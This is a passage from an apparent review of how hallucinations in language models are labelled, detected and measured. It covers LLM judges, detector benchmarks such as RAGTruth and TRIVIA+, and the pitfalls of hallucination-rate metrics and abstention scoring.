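Valjakka and colleagues also tested directly whether extra details caused the false positives. They took 140 answers that both people had labelled as sound and had GPT-5.6 Sol delete everything except the core answer, leaving the remaining words unchanged. For a question about J. D. Salinger's most famous novel, this left the sentence naming *The Catcher in the Rye* and removed the publication date, the plot and the comments on its reputation. People checked the results and rejected two. The average length of the remaining 138 fell from 48 words to 16.

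GPT-5-mini then labelled both versions with the faithfulness prompt. It flagged 73 of the original answers (52.9 per cent) and 32 of the shortened ones (23.2 per cent) as hallucinated. The label changed from hallucinated to sound for 45 answers and from sound to hallucinated for only 4. Extra details therefore caused more than half of the false positives, but nearly a quarter of the shortened answers still got the wrong label.

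With labels of this kind, a prevention method that removed only true details would appear to reduce hallucinations.

Longer answers are harder to label even with the better prompt. The three judges that agreed most closely with the human annotator disagreed with the annotator on 4 to 5 per cent of answers with up to 32 tokens, and on 18 to 19 per cent of complete answers with 96 tokens or more.

The study also shows that changing the threshold doesn't make word overlap agree well with human labels. Valjakka and colleagues searched for the ROUGE-L threshold that agreed best with those labels and found values between 0.03 and 0.07, far below the usual 0.3 or 0.5, but κ was still only 0.40 to 0.48. A threshold this low flags only answers that share almost no words with the reference. This explains why most of ROUGE's errors were misses in this study but false positives in Janiak and colleagues'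 study, which used a threshold of 0.3.

The human labels have limits too. The main results rely on one annotator, and the two people agreed less on TruthfulQA (κ = 0.69) than on the other questions. More than a quarter of the answers were cut off at a length limit. All three models that wrote the answers were small, so these effects may be larger or smaller for current models.

It can also be hard to tell whether a poor score is the fault of the detector or the labels. In *Does the Ranking Hold?*, Mittal and Mittal (2026) report that four detectors had an AUROC of 0.69 to 0.89 on TriviaQA but only 0.46 to 0.59 on TruthfulQA. They blame the TruthfulQA labels, which were based on word overlap. These labels marked about 60 per cent of two small models' answers as correct, while published figures for such models are below 30 per cent. The labels look wrong, but the detectors may have failed as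 well, because Ganesh and colleagues found that most errors on TruthfulQA are consistent. The TriviaQA figures are also uncertain, since each depends on only 5 to 12 correct answers.

### Learning from correct examples alone

Developers need labelled answers to train some detectors as well as to test them. Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) prove in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* that a detector trained only on correct statements, which are plentiful, can't in general learn to flag incorrect ones.

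They imagine a list of possible worlds, each defined by the statements that are true in it. One of these is the real world, but the detector doesn't know which. It receives true statements one at a time, possibly with repeats, and every true statement turns up eventually. After each one, it guesses whether the model ever produces a false statement. For any world on the list, it can check whether a given statement is true there, and it can also check whether the model can produce that statement. The detector succeeds if its guesses eventually become right and stay right.

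Karbasi and colleagues prove that a successful detector exists only if true statements are enough to identify the real world. Gold and Angluin had already shown that this identification is impossible for most lists of worlds.

A small example shows the difficulty. Suppose a model can produce every statement in a list numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. In one possible world all the statements are true, so the model never hallucinates. In each of the others, only the statements up to some number are true, so the model hallucinates.

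Suppose the detector receives statement 1 repeatedly. It must eventually guess that the model hallucinates, because statement 1 may be the only true one. Statement 2 then repeats until the detector makes that guess again, followed by statement 3, and so on. If this continues forever, every statement is true and the model never hallucinates. But the detector guesses infinitely often that it does, so its guesses never settle on the right answer.

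(Karbasi and colleagues use a different example, in which the worlds are the multiples of 1, of 2, of 3 and so on. Detection is actually possible there, because the greatest common divisor of the numbers received so far eventually identifies the right world. The theorem doesn't depend on the example.)

Labelled errors remove the difficulty for any list of worlds. A detector that receives every statement, true and false, with the correct label can guess that the model is sound until it receives a false statement that the model can produce. If such a statement exists, the detector will eventually receive it; otherwise, the guess was right.

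The result is a long way from practice because it assumes perfect labels and unlimited time, leaves out prompts, and concerns whether a model ever hallucinates rather than which answers are false. Karbasi and colleagues leave open how many labelled errors a detector needs and what happens if some labels are wrong. The theorem also doesn't rule out methods such as SelfCheckGPT, which needs no labelled errors because it makes the extra assumption that invented details vary between answers. Without such an assumption, a developer can't replace labelled errors with more true text.

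### A procedure for labelling

For a test on short factual questions, a tester could proceed as follows:

1. Write down the criterion before labelling anything. It should cover true details that the reference lacks, refusals, vague answers and answers that break off.
2. Have two people independently label a shared sample of answers from the models under test, looking up any specific claim that the reference doesn't settle. Calculate κ and discuss the disagreements. A hundred answers may be too few. With 300, Valjakka and colleagues' 95 per cent interval for κ ran from 0.73 to 0.88, but for the 99 from TriviaQA it ran from 0.62 to 0.94.
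3. Put the same criterion in an LLM judge's prompt and compare its labels with the human ones. Count false positives and misses separately, and check short and long answers separately.
4. If the judge is accurate enough, use it to label the remaining answers, along with other judges and prompts that pass the same check. Calculate each detector's AUROC with each set of labels and average the results. Ielanskyi and colleagues found that the standard deviation of a result from a single judge could reach 0.04, and that using four judges roughly halved it. None of the judges should also be part of a detector in the test.
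5. Include the length of the answer in the comparison as if it were a detector. If it does as well as the real detectors, check by hand whether the long answers that the judges labelled as hallucinated really contain false claims.

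## What detectors catch and miss, and which benchmarks can show it

Labelling answers is so much work that most researchers test their detectors on a benchmark that someone else has labelled. A high score on some of these benchmarks is a poor guide to how a detector will do on ordinary model output. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, researchers at Amazon list seven properties that a detector benchmark should have:

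1. Its hallucinations are natural, meaning that models made them without instructions to do so.
2. People have checked the labels in its test set.
3. Its tasks involve long source texts, in which errors are hard to find.
4. Its training set includes labels with realistic mistakes, because developers often have to train detectors on imperfect labels.
5. Its errors include both contradictions of the source and additions that the source doesn't support.
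6. Its answers come from several models.
7. Its answers cover several subject areas.

None of the 23 earlier benchmarks examined has all seven properties. This standard is a little strict, because all 23 lack the fourth property, which matters only for detectors that need training. Two of them, RAGTruth and the much smaller Dolly, have the other six. Testers still have very few published benchmarks that combine natural errors, human labels and source texts.

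Many of the studies below use the RAGTruth benchmark. According to *LUMINA* (2025), it contains 15,090 answers for training detectors and 2,700 for testing them. The answers come from GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Mistral-7B and three sizes of Llama 2. They are summaries, replies to questions about retrieved passages, or prose versions of structured data, such as a restaurant's listing. *CORTEX* (June 2026) describes RAGTruth as the only public benchmark for retrieval whose human labels are fine enough to score a detector word by word.

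### Injected and natural errors

Natural hallucinations can take a lot of work to collect. For *HalluPeer* (2026), two experts compared 1,161 real reviews of research papers with the papers themselves and found only 20 hallucinations. A developer can instead change some of the facts in correct text, or ask a model to write a wrong answer. Either method produces as many errors as the developer wants, already labeled.

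Errors that a model writes on request can be misleadingly easy to detect. HaluEval, a 2023 benchmark, contains wrong answers that GPT-3.5 was asked to write. For each benchmark, the Amazon researchers trained a small model, Mistral-7B, as a detector on one part and tested it on the rest. They also used Claude 3.5 Sonnet as an LLM judge, without training it. The table gives the F1 of each, with the AUROC in brackets. TRIVIA+ is the researchers' own benchmark.

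| Benchmark | Source of the errors | Trained detector | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | GPT-3.5, on request | 0.996 (0.999) | 0.825 (0.815) |
| RAGTruth (questions only) | Natural | 0.671 (0.871) | 0.617 (0.825) |
| TRIVIA+ | Natural | 0.663 (0.777) | 0.694 (0.766) |

Part of the drop in F1 comes from a lower share of hallucinated answers rather than harder errors. Half of HaluEval's answers are hallucinated, compared with about a third in TRIVIA+ and a fifth in this part of RAGTruth's test set. A detector that flagged every answer would therefore have an F1 of 0.67 on HaluEval, but about 0.5 on TRIVIA+ and 0.3 on RAGTruth. However, AUROC doesn't depend on the share of hallucinations, and the trained detector's AUROC also fell substantially.

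The likely reason is that the trained detector had learned what GPT-3.5's writing looks like when someone asks it for a wrong answer. The judge's AUROC was about the same on HaluEval as on RAGTruth, so HaluEval's errors don't seem to be much easier to recognise as errors. When the researchers plotted the answers by similarity, HaluEval's wrong answers formed a group of their own, while natural hallucinations were mixed in with the sound answers.

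Injected errors may still be useful for comparing judges that haven't been trained on them. In *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents*, Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2026) present HALUCHECK, a benchmark of about 42,000 pairs of sound and altered texts in English and Chinese. They tested 14 language models as judges on it and on 400 texts with natural errors. The correlation between the two sets of accuracy scores was 0.95 in English and 0.87 in Chinese. But the models ranged from Llama-3.1-8B to Gemini 3.1 Pro, and almost any reasonable test would rank those two correctly. A high correlation also doesn't mean that a judge catches the same share of natural errors as it does of injected ones.

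Qiu and colleagues trained two Qwen3 models on the injected errors in HALUCHECK. After training, the models improved on HALUCHECK's own test set and on Chinese texts from other sources, but got worse on English texts from other sources.

### TRIVIA+

The Amazon researchers built TRIVIA+ from questions and source texts in five existing collections, including trivia, web searches and medical documents. Three models answered the questions: Gemma-7B, Mixtral 8x7B and a commercial model from 2024 that the researchers couldn't name for legal reasons. The researchers kept questions on which the commercial model's answer shared very few words with the reference, so that they would find more hallucinations for the same labelling effort. This could leave out subtle errors in answers that otherwise match the reference. The benchmark has 3,224 answers, of which 1,123 (35 per cent) are hallucinated.

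A team of 18 people labelled each sentence as supported by the source text, contradicted by it, not mentioned in it, or supplementary (a remark that makes no claim about the subject). An answer counted as hallucinated if it contained even one contradicted or unmentioned sentence. The team judged faithfulness to the source text, so a true sentence could still be labelled "not mentioned".

Two people labelled each answer in the first third of the data. If they disagreed, the researchers added two more people, and then another two if there was still no clear majority. For the rest of the data, they dropped the least accurate annotators and had three people label each answer.

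Even after two rounds of training, individual annotators were right about 77 per cent of the time. When two agreed, they were right 89 per cent of the time. Fleiss' kappa, a version of κ for more than two people, was 0.46. If the annotators' mistakes were independent, a majority of three would be right about 87 per cent of the time. Annotators probably make mistakes on the same difficult texts, so voting may help less than that, although dropping the weakest annotators would have helped.

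People can agree much more closely on easier material. In *Halluscoring 2026* (2026), two annotators who had a verified answer and supporting evidence labelled responses from 17 models, and their agreement (κ) was between 0.94 and 0.98 for every model. The TRIVIA+ annotators had to search source texts of up to 94,000 characters themselves.

The best detector on TRIVIA+ was the plain LLM judge, with an F1 of 0.694. It caught 82 per cent of the hallucinated answers, but 40 per cent of its flags were wrong. Together with its accuracy, these figures imply a specificity of about 71 per cent. By Li's rule, a tester using this judge to compare a model with and without a prevention method would measure only about half the true difference in hallucination rate, even if the judge's error rates were the same in both cases.

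All the detectors did worse on long texts. The judge's F1 was 0.09 lower on source texts of over 5,000 characters than on those of under 1,000, and the F1 of a version of SelfCheckGPT was 0.23 lower. Some of the drop could come from the long texts having a different share of hallucinations or worse labels. But some detectors failed outright because of the length. ReDeEP, which uses the model's attention patterns, could not process between 14 and 22 per cent of the answers.

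Using an LLM's labels also inflated the scores of LLM-based detectors. A judge with three worked examples in its prompt had an F1 of 0.929 on the LLM's labels, compared with 0.692 on the human ones, although only 75 per cent of the LLM's labels were right. The inflation was much smaller for the trained Mistral detector (0.708 compared with 0.663), which has less in common with the labelling model.

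### Results with judges from 2026

Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from 2024, and newer judges might do much better. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) compared OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol on six benchmarks with five decision models, which return a verdict and a probability instead of writing text.

Their main measure is balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity. On 2,675 answers from RAGTruth, GPT-6 Sol and a decision model from Perplexity both scored 82.7 per cent, but they made opposite mistakes:

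| | Hallucinated answers caught | Sound answers flagged | Rate it would report |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 94% | 29% | 52% |
| Perplexity's decision model | 69% | 3% | 26% |

The last column applies the flagged-rate formula to these figures. Human annotators labelled 35 per cent of the answers as hallucinated. A tester who chose between the two by balanced accuracy could therefore report a hallucination rate twice as high with one as with the other. Perplexity's model cost less than 1 per cent as much to run.

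The choice of detector also matters when comparing models. Perplexity's model had a balanced accuracy of 85 per cent on answers from Llama 2, but only 54 per cent, close to guessing, on answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-6 Sol scored 78 and 80 per cent respectively. With Perplexity's model as the detector, switching from Llama 2 to GPT-4 would change the detector's accuracy as well as the hallucination rate.

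GPT-6 Sol did better on injected errors than on natural ones. It caught 92 per cent of the invented people, things and attributions in HADTest, where GPT-4o had inserted one factual error into each altered answer. It caught 71 per cent of the invented items in FAVABench, where people had marked errors in ordinary answers. FAVABench contains only 48 answers of this kind, and the two benchmarks differ in other ways, so the gap is only a rough estimate of the effect of injecting errors.

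The judge's stated confidence is not much help in finding its mistakes. GPT-6 Sol gave a confidence rating of at least 90 per cent for 88 per cent of its verdicts, and those verdicts included 69 per cent of its errors.

### Errors that the annotators missed

Some of GPT-6 Sol's false positives on RAGTruth may be real hallucinations that human annotators missed. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) compares RAGTruth's original labels with a revised set. The two sets differ on 1,546 answers, 676 of which had no marked errors originally but at least one in the revised set. In one of these answers, the model wrote "100 passengers and 5 crew" when the source reported that an illness had affected 100 people, including 95 passengers and 5 crew. The most common type of added error, at 39 per cent, was a generalisation that went further than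 the source.

*Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (2025) describes another project, in which a language model suggested possible errors in summaries and people accepted or rejected each one. This raised the number of labelled errors from 1,627 to 2,131, so nearly a quarter of the errors in the final set were missing from the earlier labels.

Hallucinations missed in labelling make a good detector look worse, because its correct flags are counted as false positives. Suppose 10 per cent of the RAGTruth answers labelled as sound contain a hallucination, and GPT-6 Sol flags 90 per cent of these. Its false-positive rate on the answers that are really sound would then be 22 per cent instead of 29.

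However, a tester can't assume that the model is right when it disagrees with the annotators, so someone still has to look at the disputed answers. *LEMON* (2026) extends RAGTruth with answers from three newer models and uses Qwen2.5-32B to label them. A check of these labels found that the labelling model rarely missed a clear hallucination, and that its main mistake was flagging sound text.

### Detectors outside their training data

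A score from one benchmark can't show whether a detector works on other kinds of text. Huang and Lane published SHAM-Bench in October 2026. They built it by converting six existing human-labelled datasets to one format. It covers six tasks: questions with a source text, questions without one, biographies, summaries, translations, and descriptions of structured data.

Huang and Lane scored detectors by the overlap between the words they flagged and the words people had marked. A Llama 2 model trained on RAGTruth had an F1 of 0.865 on RAGTruth's questions but averaged only 0.518 over the six tasks. GPT-5-mini, with a prompt and no special training, averaged 0.498. Its scores varied less across the tasks, with a standard deviation of 0.07, compared with 0.19 for the trained model.

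The averages favor the trained model because RAGTruth supplies all the examples for two of the six tasks and some for a third. On the six parts of SHAM-Bench that come from other datasets, the trained model's average F1 is 0.37, compared with 0.46 for GPT-5-mini. The trained model might still be the best choice for answers that closely resemble RAGTruth, but prompted GPT-5-mini is the safer choice for other text.

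Letting the prompted model reason before giving its verdict also helped. Without reasoning, GPT-5-mini's average was 0.425. The small model Qwen3-4B improved from 0.298 to 0.442 with reasoning.

Trained detectors partly reproduce the hallucination rate in their training data. The model trained on RAGTruth, where most summaries contain few errors, marked few errors in every set of summaries, including one in which people had marked almost half the words. A detector called PsiloQA, for which 96 per cent of the training examples contained hallucinations, flagged far too much text in datasets where hallucinations were rare. In a test of prevention, a detector that tends to find the same rate everywhere will understate the difference between two models.

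SHAM-Bench also shows how much bad labels can affect a result. GPT-5-mini marked 75 per cent of the 10,066 labelled errors, at least in part. Huang and Lane had GPT-5.4 sort the errors GPT-5-mini missed, and it classed 64 per cent as labelling mistakes. If those classifications are right, GPT-5-mini found about 89 per cent of the real errors. However, no person checked the sorting, and two models from the same company may overlook the same errors.

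### Why scores from different benchmarks can't be compared

A detector that scores 0.9 on one benchmark may be worse than one that scores 0.5 on another. The first benchmark's errors may be easier to detect or more common, but the unit of scoring also matters. Suppose a detector marks "opened in May 1932" in the answer "The bridge opened in May 1932", where only the year is wrong. If the benchmark counts sentences, the detector has found the faulty sentence and its F1 is 1. If the benchmark counts words, only one of the four marked words is wrong, so the F1 is 0.4. If the boundaries have to match exactly, the F1 is 0.

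Belikova and Rykov give a similar example in their Mycelium study. They score the same detector output against labels for characters, words, named items and sentences, and the score ranges from 0.27 to 1.00.

They also measured how well people would do by these standards, using 154 English answers from Mu-SHROOM, a dataset in which about 11 people marked each answer. They scored one person's marks like a detector's output, against the words that most of the others had marked. The average F1 was 0.65 when they counted overlapping characters, but 0.29 when the boundaries had to match exactly.

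A span-level F1 of about 0.65 may therefore be close to the best anyone could expect on this dataset. GPT-5-mini scored 0.642 on it in SHAM-Bench. Huang and Lane counted tokens instead of characters, so the two figures are only roughly comparable. Still, GPT-5-mini's labels seem to match the group's about as well as one more person's would.

Belikova and Rykov propose a more lenient measure, Span Coverage F1, which gives full credit if the detector's marks fall inside the labeled errors. It does not penalize a detector for marking only the wrong digit of a date. But a detector could get a perfect score by marking one character in each error, so they recommend reporting Span Coverage F1 alongside a measure of overlap.

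Benchmarks also categorize errors differently. RAGTruth's "baseless information" category partly overlaps with FAVABench's separate categories for "invented" and "unverifiable" claims. The best way to compare types of error is to use results from a single detector and look at its false positives too.

### How well one judge catches different errors

The table gives Liu and colleagues' results for GPT-6 Sol. The third column is the share of answers without the relevant error that GPT-6 Sol wrongly flagged in the same dataset.

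| Type of error | Caught | Wrongly flagged | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious conflict with the source, or obvious unsupported addition | 95% | 29% | 866 natural cases, RAGTruth |
| Subtle conflict or addition only | 78% | 29% | 77 natural cases, RAGTruth |
| Wrong fact about a real person or thing | 83% | 48% | 224 natural cases, FAVABench |
| Invented person, thing or event | 71% | 22% | 48 natural cases, FAVABench |
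| Opinion or unverifiable claim presented as fact | 54% | 22% | 138 natural cases, FAVABench |
| Contradiction inserted as an extra sentence | 93% | 13% | 178 injected cases, ContraDoc |
| Contradiction made by replacing a sentence | 53% | 13% | 271 injected cases, ContraDoc |
| Contradiction between steps of reasoning | 37% | 7% | 89 cases, ROSCOE |

GPT-6 Sol is most reliable when it has the source and the error is obvious. The 83 per cent for wrong facts overstates how well the judge detects them, because the judge also flagged almost half of the answers that had no factual errors. The contradictions in the last three rows are related errors, but not always hallucinations.

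Detectors are also more likely to catch an answer that contains several errors. In RAGTruth, GPT-6 Sol caught 91 per cent of answers with one marked error and 99 per cent of those with three or more. Perplexity's decision model caught 57 and 96 per cent, respectively.

This can exaggerate the effect of a prevention method. Suppose each of a model's answers contains three errors, and a method removes two of them. At the rates above, Perplexity's model would flag 96 of 100 answers without the method and 57 with it. The share of answers with a hallucination would seem to have dropped by 41 per cent, although every answer still contains one. A tester would have to count claims or spans to measure the improvement properly.

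### Gaps in the benchmarks

There is little evidence on how well detectors work on long documents. The average source text in TRIVIA+ has 9,300 characters, only a few pages. *Fast and Faithful* (2026) tests a detector on documents of 8,000 to 24,000 tokens, but its developers injected the errors and labelled them automatically. In *LongNovel* (2026), a benchmark of summaries of novels, models tended to perform worse as the text got longer. With the longest texts, some models wrote a summary of the novel instead of checking the one they had been given.

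There is also little recent evidence on conversations with several turns. DiaHalu, a collection of such conversations with human labels, dates from 2024. Liu and colleagues tested judges on longer conversations, but the judges checked whether an answer followed the user's instructions. On that task, GPT-6 Sol's balanced accuracy was 79 per cent for a single turn and 72 per cent for several.

For agents, a tester has to check a trajectory, the record of everything the agent planned, did and received from its tools. For example, an agent might look up a person's ID number, receive 5 and report 8. Qiu and colleagues found that the best of their 14 judges were right about 72 per cent of the time on English trajectories with injected errors, compared with 85 per cent on English text and 50 per cent for guessing.

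Scores on injected agent errors also poorly predict performance on natural ones. When Qiu and colleagues compared their results with those on *AgentHallu* (2026), a set of 693 human-labelled trajectories from seven agents, the correlation between accuracy scores was only 0.17. Larger sets of natural trajectories would be slow to label. In *Beyond Final Answers* (2026), reviewers spent 8 to 12 minutes on each trajectory, even when they started from a model's assessment. At that speed, one person would need about 130 to 200 hours to label 1,000 trajectories. Some of the model's assessments were wrong because the model mistook an agent's accurate report of a tool failure for a hallucination.

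Specialist fields may have too few natural errors to measure a detector's sensitivity precisely. If a detector caught 16 of the 20 hallucinations in HalluPeer's real reviews, its sensitivity would be 80 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval from about 58 to 92.

Most of the detector benchmarks above are in English. Mu-SHROOM covers 14 languages but contains only answers to questions, and SHAM-Bench uses only its English part. On Chinese agent trajectories in HALUCHECK, Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 65 per cent of the time, and the other 13 judges did about as well as guessing. Faulty examples may explain some of this low accuracy. In a manual check, only 84 per cent of the injected errors in these trajectories were valid, compared with 92 per cent in English.

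Finally, most of the human-labelled answers come from old models. RAGTruth and a 2021 dataset of summaries and translations supply about four-fifths of SHAM-Bench, and the systems behind the 2021 dataset predate today's large language models. Benchmark developers can cover newer models quickly by having an LLM label the answers, as *OpenHalDet* (2026) does for many tasks at once, but this may inflate the scores in the same way as on TRIVIA+.

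## Choosing the questions on which to test prevention

The benchmarks in the previous section consist of answers that models have already written. They can rank detectors, but they can't test a prevention method, because that requires asking a model questions with and without the method. Without the method, the model must get a fair number of them wrong, or there is nothing to improve. These errors must also be the kind the method targets. Testing a method that makes a model decline more often requires some questions the model can't answer, while testing retrieval requires questions whose answers can be found in documents.

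### Short questions with one right answer

The abstention experiment with Grok 4 used SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of short questions. Its grader sorts responses into right, wrong and not attempted, so a tester can count how many false answers an abstention method removes and how many right ones it loses. Without web search, Grok 4 got nearly half of the questions wrong, which left many errors to prevent.

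SimpleQA leaves little room to measure improvement in models that can search the web. Fan and colleagues cite a score of 95.1 per cent for GPT-5-thinking with search, which means it missed about 212 of the 4,326 questions. They also cite an estimate that about 3 per cent of the benchmark's own answers are wrong. If those errors account for 130 of the misses, only about 80 real failures are left, and a method that prevented half of them would raise the score by less than one point. In 2025 Google researchers released SimpleQA Verified, a corrected selection of 1,000 questions with fewer errors in the answer key, but a model with search can presumably still find most of the answers.

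Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, maintains a harder set. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Models answer them without search or other tools. In October 2026 the company removed questions that had become too easy, leaving 3,000. Even on this set, the room for improvement is shrinking. The highest accuracy was 67 per cent in September, before the change, and Claude Fable 5.2 already scores 79 per cent on the harder questions (Artificial Analysis, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*).

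For each run of HalluLens, Bang and colleagues generate 5,000 new short questions from Wikipedia, taking 500 pages from each of ten difficulty levels so that every set is about equally hard. They estimate a page's difficulty from how central it is in Wikipedia's network of links. A model can't have memorised the questions, although it has probably read the pages. To test a prevention method, a tester should generate one set and use it on the model both with and without the method.

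### Invented names

Another part of HalluLens consists of questions about things that don't exist, such as an animal called *Penapis lusitanica* or a printer brand called JetPrintIMIO. The tester can grade the answers without looking anything up, because any description of the animal or the printer is a hallucination. These questions are useful for testing methods that train a model to detect when it lacks the information to answer.

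But a model can also do well on them by refusing nearly everything. For some of the models Bang and colleagues tested, the table compares how often each refused the answerable Wikipedia questions with how often it described an invented thing as real.

| Model | Refused an answerable question | Described an invented thing |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83% | 13% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 57% | 7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 20% | 41% |
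| Mistral-7B | 8% | 86% |
| GPT-4o | 4% | 42% |

The small Llama-3.1-8B looks much more reliable than GPT-4o when tested only on invented names, but it also refused five out of six questions whose answers are in Wikipedia. A tester who uses invented names should therefore always include real ones and report both figures.

Invented names may also be easier for a model to recognise than real but obscure ones. Fan and colleagues wrote 350 short questions, some about invented artworks and research papers and others about real ones that few people know, such as works in local galleries and papers with fewer than 50 citations. Models tended to decline the questions about invented items and to give false answers about the obscure ones. Fan and colleagues suspect that models guess about obscure items because the training data contains a few traces of them, whereas it contains none of the invented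 ones. If so, a method could score almost perfectly on invented names and still prevent few errors about obscure real subjects.

The same questions gave conflicting results for one possible prevention method, letting the model reason before it answers. With reasoning switched on, GPT-5.2 declined many more questions, especially about obscure items, while DeepSeek's models tended to decline fewer.

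### Long answers

LongFact consists of prompts for detailed answers about specific subjects, and a detector checks the claims in each answer one by one. Unlike short questions, it can be used to test whether a method reduces the small errors that accumulate in a long text. However, most of its subjects are well documented online, and Fan and colleagues report that the share of false claims has fallen to around 1 per cent for the GPT-5 family, even without search.

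At that level the detector's false positives outnumber the real errors. Suppose a detector catches 80 per cent of errors and flags only 2 per cent of sound claims. If 1 per cent of claims are wrong, it flags about 2.8 per cent of all claims. If a method halves the true error rate, the flagged rate falls to about 2.4 per cent, so the tester would report a reduction of 14 per cent instead of 50. LongFact is still useful for weaker models, such as the Llama model on which Obeso and colleagues tested their probes.

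The HalluLens questions that call for long answers left more room for improvement, at least with models from 2024, even though they come from Wikipedia pages that the models were presumably trained on. Wikipedia supported 71 per cent of GPT-4o's claims and 57 per cent of Llama-3.1-405B's. Bang and colleagues also score recall, which gives credit for up to 32 supported claims in an answer. If a method reduces false claims only by making answers very short, recall will drop.

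### Conversations on specialist subjects

HalluHard, whose judge was described earlier, was still difficult for the strongest models of late 2025. It has 950 opening questions: 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. One legal question is whether a court should admit testimony that a mechanic talked about visiting his mother in a distant city the night before an alleged assault. Half of the research questions come from papers with more than 1,000 citations, and half from papers with 5 to 30.

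After the model answers, a second language model plays the user, reading the conversation and asking a follow-up question. It does this twice, so each conversation contains three answers. To save money, Fan and colleagues ran only 500 of the 950 conversations, 100 in each of the first three fields and all 200 on programming. They checked up to five claims from each answer in the first three fields. In programming, they counted a whole answer as hallucinated if it tried to install, import or call something that doesn't exist.

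HalluHard tests two models both with and without web search, which makes it one of the few benchmarks with published results for a prevention method. The table gives the hallucination rates in per cent.

| Field | Claude Opus 4.5 | With search | GPT-5.2-thinking | With search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 44.8 | 33.0 | 33.5 | 35.6 |
| Research questions | 84.0 | 29.6 | 75.3 | 52.6 |
| Medical guidelines | 85.6 | 29.2 | 74.0 | 48.8 |
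| Programming | 25.7 | 29.0 | 32.2 | 15.8 |
| Average | 60.0 | 30.2 | 53.8 | 38.2 |

Search halved Opus 4.5's average hallucination rate, but that average mixes shares of answers (for programming) with shares of claims (for the other fields). The effect also varied widely by field. Search helped both models a great deal with research and medicine, but the rate rose by 2 or 3 points for Opus on programming and for GPT-5.2 on legal cases. Increases that small could easily be chance.

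Another comparison in the paper suggests how much these rates can vary. On legal cases, GPT-5.2 had a rate of 46.4 per cent without reasoning, 28.8 with low reasoning effort, 33.5 with medium and 25.7 with high. Reasoning clearly helped, but there is no obvious reason for medium effort to be worse than low. The test used only 100 conversations, and claims from the same conversation tend to be right or wrong together, so a gap of 5 points may be due to chance. For Opus 4.5, effort made almost no difference.

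Search prevented invented references better than it prevented false statements about real ones. On research questions, it reduced the share of Opus's claims with a faulty reference from 38.6 to 7.0 per cent, and the share whose content the source did not support from 83.9 to 29.5 per cent. For GPT-5.2-thinking, the second share fell only from 73.8 to 51.6 per cent. Many research papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open from the search results.

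The follow-up questions reveal errors that a single question would miss. In the fields that require citations, hallucination rates rose in later answers, and between 3 and 20 per cent of the faulty references in a first answer reappeared later. A method that prevents an early mistake might therefore also prevent repeats of it. In programming, the rates fell, apparently because users' requests become narrower as a conversation goes on.

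However, the follow-ups also make it harder to compare a model with search to the same model without it. The second model writes them in response to the first model's answers, so the two versions receive different questions after the first turn. A tester could avoid this by comparing only the first answers, or by writing the follow-ups in advance and using them for both versions, although some would then fit the conversation badly.

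### Three hallucination rates from the same answers

A model's responses to short questions fall into at least three groups: right, wrong and declined. Suppose a model gets 500 of 1,000 questions right and 100 wrong, and declines the other 400. Researchers variously calculate its hallucination rate as 10 per cent of all questions, 16.7 per cent of the questions it attempted, or 20 per cent of the questions it did not answer correctly.

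The choice of questions can determine whether a method appears to work. In the table below, the second row shows a method that makes the model more cautious, and the third shows retrieval that supplies many missing answers.

| | Right | Wrong | Declined | Wrong, of all | Wrong, of attempted | Wrong, of not right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 500 | 100 | 400 | 10% | 16.7% | 20% |
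| More caution | 450 | 50 | 500 | 5% | 10% | 9.1% |
| Retrieval | 710 | 90 | 200 | 9% | 11.3% | 31.0% |

With retrieval, the model gives more right answers and fewer wrong ones. But the rate in the last column rises from 20 to 31 per cent, because the number of questions the model did not answer correctly fell by a larger proportion than the number of wrong answers. That rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it doesn't have the right one, so it is a poor measure of how often a user will receive a false answer.

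Real results can differ just as much depending on which questions are counted. Bang and colleagues report that Llama-3.1-8B gave wrong answers to 48 per cent of the questions it attempted, and GPT-4o to 45 per cent. Their figures work out at 8 per cent of all questions for Llama and 43 per cent for GPT-4o, because Llama rarely attempted an answer, and at 9 and 91 per cent of the questions each model did not answer correctly.

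AA-Omniscience uses this last denominator. Artificial Analysis divides a model's incorrect answers by the total of incorrect, partial and declined ones, so the rate is easy to misread. In November 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) reported that Google's model hallucinated at that rate on factual questions. Artificial Analysis' page lists the model, at its medium setting, at 4 per cent, the lowest rate listed. But this is a percentage of the questions the model did not get right. Voss places it among the models with at least 45 per cent of answers correct, so it gave wrong answers to at most 2.3 per cent of all the questions.

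The same definition makes the most accurate model look alarming. Claude Fable 5.2 has an accuracy of 79 per cent and a net score (the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones) of 67. It therefore got about 12 per cent of the questions wrong and declined or only partly answered about 9 per cent, which gives a hallucination rate of roughly 57 per cent (12 ÷ 21). Someone who mistook this for a share of all questions would conclude that the model is wrong more often than right.

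At the other extreme, a model that declined every question would have a hallucination rate of zero. In September 2026, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate Artificial Analysis listed, 1 per cent. A tester can avoid these problems by publishing the numbers of right, wrong, partial and declined answers, so that readers can calculate any of the rates.

### A penalty for wrong answers

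A single score can include both right and wrong answers if it sets a price on the wrong ones. Kalai and colleagues propose choosing a confidence threshold, t, and stating it in the instructions. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If the model has a probability p of being right, its expected score for answering is:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

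This is zero when p equals t and positive when p is higher, so a model maximises its score by answering only when its confidence exceeds the stated threshold. At t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. The paper's list of examples gives 2, which is the penalty for a threshold of two-thirds. The table shows the expected score for answering at two levels of confidence.

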